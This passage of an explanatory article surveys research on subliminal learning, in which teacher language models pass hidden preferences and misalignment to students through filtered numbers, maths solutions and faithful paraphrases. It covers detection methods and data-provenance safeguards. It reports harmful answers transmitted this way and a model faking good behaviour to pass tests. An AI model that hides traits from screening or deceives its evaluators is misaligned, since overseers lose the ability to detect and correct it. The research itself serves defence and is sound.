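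The researchers also tested a more serious trait. Earlier research had found that training a model to write insecure computer code can make it behave badly in general. They trained GPT-4.1 this way to serve as the teacher, had it produce numbers, and removed 34 numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666. The student gave harmful answers to harmless questions almost 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for students of well-behaved teachers. In another test, the teacher wrote out solutions to school mathematics problems. A filter removed every wrong answer and everything that another model considered even slightly suspicious, which was more than half of what the teacher wrote. The student still gave harmful answers, some of which recommended murder, about 8% of the time.

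Two results suggest that the numbers did not contain a code for owls that the filter had missed. When Cloud and colleagues put the same numbers into a model's input instead of training on them, the model's preferences did not change. Students built on a different base model from the teacher's did not reliably acquire the preference, although a code with a meaning of its own should have worked on them too. The one exception was GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which affected each other and reportedly began from the same parameters.

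### Why the starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues proved that a small training step on a teacher's output generally moves the student towards the teacher if both began with the same parameters. The argument is short when the student learns to match the teacher's numerical outputs by reducing the squared difference. Suppose special training has moved the teacher's parameters by a small amount Δ. On some input, the teacher's output now differs from the student's by about JΔ, where J is a table of slopes that shows how much each output changes with each parameter. One training step of size η then moves the student by

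Δₛ = η · JᵀJΔ

To compare the two movements, multiply them entry by entry and add up the results:

ΔᵀΔₛ = η · ‖JΔ‖²

The right side is a squared length, so it cannot be negative. Unless it is zero, the student moves partly in the direction of the teacher's special training, whatever the input was about.

For example, a model might have two parameters and the output θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂. The teacher and the student both start at (0, 0), and special training moves the teacher to (0.1, 0.2). On the input (1, 1), the teacher's output is 0.3 and the student's is 0. A step with η = 0.1 moves the student to (0.03, 0.03), so both of its parameters rise, as the teacher's did. A student that started at (0.5, 0) would output 0.5 on the same input. A step toward 0.3 would lower both of its parameters, whereas the special training raised the teacher's.

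The proof covers one small training step, but the real students trained for many. The teacher in the owl experiment also had an extra instruction rather than altered parameters, though Cloud and colleagues also found the effect with teachers they had trained to prefer an animal. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) adds evidence that the parameters matter more than the meaning of the text. Adding random noise to the parameters of both teacher and student made the transfer 1.9 times as strong in a Gemma model and 1.3 times as strong in a Llama model.

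### How fragile the effect is

Subliminal learning is much less dependable in models whose parameters are public. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that there it results from a popular shortcut in training. LoRA leaves a model's original table of parameters W₀ alone and learns a correction to it:

W = W₀ + (α/r) · BA

B is a tall, narrow table whose width is the rank r, and A is a short, wide table whose height is also r. The user chooses α, a number that scales the correction. For a table with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, a correction of rank 8 has 64,000 adjustable numbers instead of 16 million.

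Nief and colleagues trained the open model Qwen2.5-7B on numbers from a teacher model that preferred wolves. Qwen named wolves 8.9% of the time before training, and afterwards 20.8% of the time at rank 8, 50.4% at rank 32 and 22.0% at rank 256. For the animals they tested, the effect disappeared when they trained all the parameters.

Whether the trait appeared also depended on the system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the user's question. The training examples began with Qwen's usual system prompt, which gives the model's name and maker. When the researchers left this prompt out of the test, the rank-32 student named wolves only 12.9% of the time. So testing the finished model can also miss an acquired trait if the tester's prompts differ from those in the training data.

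Calling the effect an artifact may be too dismissive, though. Cloud and colleagues proved their theorem without assuming LoRA, and they also found the effect in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. OpenAI does not disclose how its training service works, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the strong results with its models depend on a similar shortcut.

### Faithful paraphrases

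Developers rarely train models on lists of numbers, but many use text that a model has rewritten. *You Didn't Have to Say it Like that* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) tested whether a preference can pass through such text even if each rewritten sentence means the same as the original. The experiment is the closest modern parallel to checking a gloss against its source.

The researchers started with 1,000 sentences that another model had written on subjects unrelated to animals, such as microscopes and software updates. The teacher, a copy of GPT-4.1 nano instructed to love dolphins, was told to paraphrase each sentence about 15 times without distorting its meaning. A second model, GPT-4o-mini, scored each paraphrase's fidelity to the original from 0 to 1, and the researchers discarded anything that scored 0.95 or less. They also discarded paraphrases containing any word from a long list associated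 with dolphins, including "ocean", "swim" and "sonar". The student, another copy of GPT-4.1 nano, trained on 10,000 of the remaining pairs of sentences and paraphrases.

As a control, the same model paraphrased the same sentences without the instruction about dolphins. These paraphrases went through the same filter, and another student trained on them. Any effect of the original sentences, the filter or the training should have appeared in both students. The student of the dolphin-loving teacher named dolphins as its favourite animal 19.1 percentage points more often than the control student.

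Gisler and colleagues then made the test harder with 1,000 sentences that insulted dolphins, such as "A dolphin's bloated appearance is aesthetically displeasing." The teacher still had to paraphrase them faithfully. Its student named dolphins 18.1 points more often than the control student did. The table gives the results for all the animals as differences from the control:

| Teacher's favourite animal | Unrelated sentences | Sentences hostile to the animal |
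|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | +19.1 points | +18.1 points |
| Eagle | +11.1 | +12.8 |
| Owl | +3.6 (not statistically significant) | Not tested |
| Elephant | +2.6 | Not tested |
| Wolf | +2.1 | Not tested |

The effect was therefore strong for two of the five animals. The small differences for elephants and wolves are less certain than the significance tests suggest, because the tests account for variation among the 50 questions but not among repeated training runs.

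Frequent mention of dolphins cannot explain the result with the insults. The control student's training text mentioned dolphins just as often. It named them 34.4% of the time, compared with 31.8% for the model before training, a difference small enough to be chance. But this control also weakens the claim that the preference overcame hostile content. Training on ten thousand insults did not make the control student name dolphins less often, so the preference had little to overcome. Gisler and colleagues acknowledge that paraphrasing puts little pressure on a model's preferences, and that a task such as expressing opinions might block the transfer.

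### How faithful were they?

The comparison of paraphrases with originals could contain errors, because models did nearly all of it and the researchers had no people check the paraphrases independently. Another model, GPT-5-mini, rescored samples from the dolphin and eagle experiments and rejected between 1.1% and 2.1% of the paraphrases the first judge had accepted. Most of the rejected paraphrases were clumsy rather than favourable to the animal. One of them, "Canyons form as water erodes and shape rock formations", has a grammatical mistake but is unrelated to dolphins.

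A few paraphrases did change the meaning. One original recommended reallocating the money spent on dolphins, and its paraphrase recommended "redirecting funds towards dolphins". The researchers read the rejected paraphrases of the dolphin insults and found seven that had softened or reversed the original, about 0.3% of the accepted sample. At that rate, around 30 of the 10,000 training examples would have been softened or reversed in the same way. These are unlikely to account for the 18 points, since the unrelated sentences, which did not mention dolphins, had about the same effect.

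The researchers also looked for words that the dolphin-loving teacher used more often than the control. The teacher used "wave" five times and the control used it once, but the word fit its context, as in a definition of frequency as the rate at which a sound wave vibrates. They could not rule out a subtle difference in meaning that both judges had missed.

If the paraphrases did not distort the originals, the teacher's preference affected only which of several equally accurate wordings it chose. A scribe's spelling can likewise show where he was trained without changing the meaning of the text. Erasmus recognised such a sign in the missing Greek articles of Codex Montfortianus, but nobody has yet identified one in the dolphin paraphrases. If the sign is a slight tendency spread over thousands of faithful sentences, comparing each paraphrase with its original could not reveal it.

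Other studies from 2026 have also found that training data can pass a screening and still misalign a model.

### Looking for the responsible numbers

Data attribution might succeed where reading fails, because it does not depend on what a text means. Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues tested this on lists of numbers in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026), using three open models with 1, 3 and 7 billion parameters and three animals for each. They ranked the training data with the influence method EK-FAC and two simpler methods that compare gradient directions, then trained new student models on the highest- or lowest-ranked parts.

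The best example was a preference for dogs in the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. The top 30% of the lists had as much effect as all of them. When the researchers ranked single tokens instead of whole lists, the top 10% were enough. For a preference for elephants in the same model, the ranking separated the data much less clearly.

To compare the methods, they calculated a score:

score = (top tenth − bottom tenth) / (all data − no training)

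Each term is the share of answers that name the animal. Suppose training on all the data raises that share from 10% to 50%. If students trained on the top tenth name the animal 35% of the time, and those trained on the bottom tenth name it 15% of the time, the score is (35 − 15)/(50 − 10), or 0.5. A useless ranking would score about 0.

With single tokens, EK-FAC scored between 0.25 and 1.30 in every case. With whole lists, its score was statistically indistinguishable from zero in three of the nine combinations of model and animal. The simpler methods had no significant effect in more than a third of the settings. A likely reason is that only a few tokens matter and averaging hides them, as Yu and colleagues found with invented facts.

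A different approach usually did better with tokens. If several teachers with different favourite animals choose their most probable numbers, their lists are nearly identical. The tokens that differ are called divergence tokens, and earlier research had found that excluding them from training largely prevents the transfer. But an outside investigator would seldom have the other teachers needed for this comparison.

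Attribution requires the investigator to know which trait to look for. EK-FAC measured how much each number contributed to the answer "dog", so an investigator would have to suspect that answer before using the method. Hadley and Gultepe report that the gradients of subliminal data correlate with the change they made inside the teacher to give it a trait. They consider this correlation promising for audits, but they also knew the trait in advance because they had chosen it.

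### Finding a trait nobody has named

In October 2026, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues published a method that does not require anyone to name the trait first (*Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*). They had one teacher produce datasets for several tasks, such as listing numbers, listing colours and summarising news stories. They trained a separate copy of the same base model on each dataset and recorded how its parameters changed. The useful skills should differ from task to task, but if the teacher's preference gets into everything it writes, that preference should change the parameters by about the same amount each time.

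If Δ̄ is the average of these changes and S is a table of how much they vary from one dataset to another, the estimated direction of the trait is

û = S⁻¹Δ̄ / ‖S⁻¹Δ̄‖

Here S⁻¹ is the inverse of S, and dividing by the length only scales the result to length 1. In the simplest case, the formula divides the average change in each direction by its variance. Suppose four datasets move the parameters by 0.9, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.1 in the direction of the trait, and by 2, 2, 10 and 10 in the direction of some skill. The averages are 1 for the trait and 6 for the skill, so the skill dominates. But the variances are 0.01 and 16, and dividing by them gives 100 for the trait and 0.375 for the skill.

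To find out which trait the direction represented, the researchers pushed a trained model far along it. The model began to mention the teacher's favourite animal when answering unrelated questions, such as one about the capital of France. If they pushed too far, it produced nonsense. Once they knew the trait, they could subtract the direction from a student's parameters. In every task where they measured performance, subtracting some amount removed the preference with almost no loss of skill. They worked out the direction for each task from the other nine, so the result does not depend on having seen the same dataset before.

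Egan and colleagues prove that the method works if the trait affects every dataset more consistently than any skill does, and if the tasks do not require the trait. They tested only one model, Qwen2.5-7B, with animal preferences and rank-8 LoRA. The formula always gives some direction, even when there is no trait, so a person has to interpret it. They did not test traits that appear only in response to a trigger, and these may affect the datasets less consistently.

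### Testing the model that wrote the data

Gisler and colleagues suggest the simpler safeguard of recording which model wrote the data and testing that model. Cloud and colleagues also want safety evaluations to cover the origins of data and models. In the dolphin experiment, the paraphrases gave no sign of the teacher's preference, but asking the teacher for its favourite animal would probably have revealed it at once.

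But the record would have to include more than the model's name. GPT-4.1 nano wrote both the dolphin-loving paraphrases and the control ones, and only the system prompt differed. A record of the name alone would be the same for both, and testing the model without the prompt would have shown nothing unusual. The developer would need to save the complete instructions and the exact version of the model, and test the two together.

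A record of the base model would also be useful. Subliminal learning mostly requires a shared starting point, so a developer could have an unrelated model write the training text. This might not always be enough. Gisler and colleagues cite a study by Draganov and colleagues in which preferences passed between different base models through ordinary written answers, although traces of the preferences remained in the text.

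Developers can keep such records for text they commission, but web pages seldom indicate whether a model wrote them, or which one. Testing the model that wrote the text also reveals only the traits that testers think to look for, and Cloud and colleagues warn that a model faking good behaviour may pass. Egan and colleagues' method could help with unknown traits, but it needs several datasets from the same teacher model, so it also depends on records of which model wrote them.
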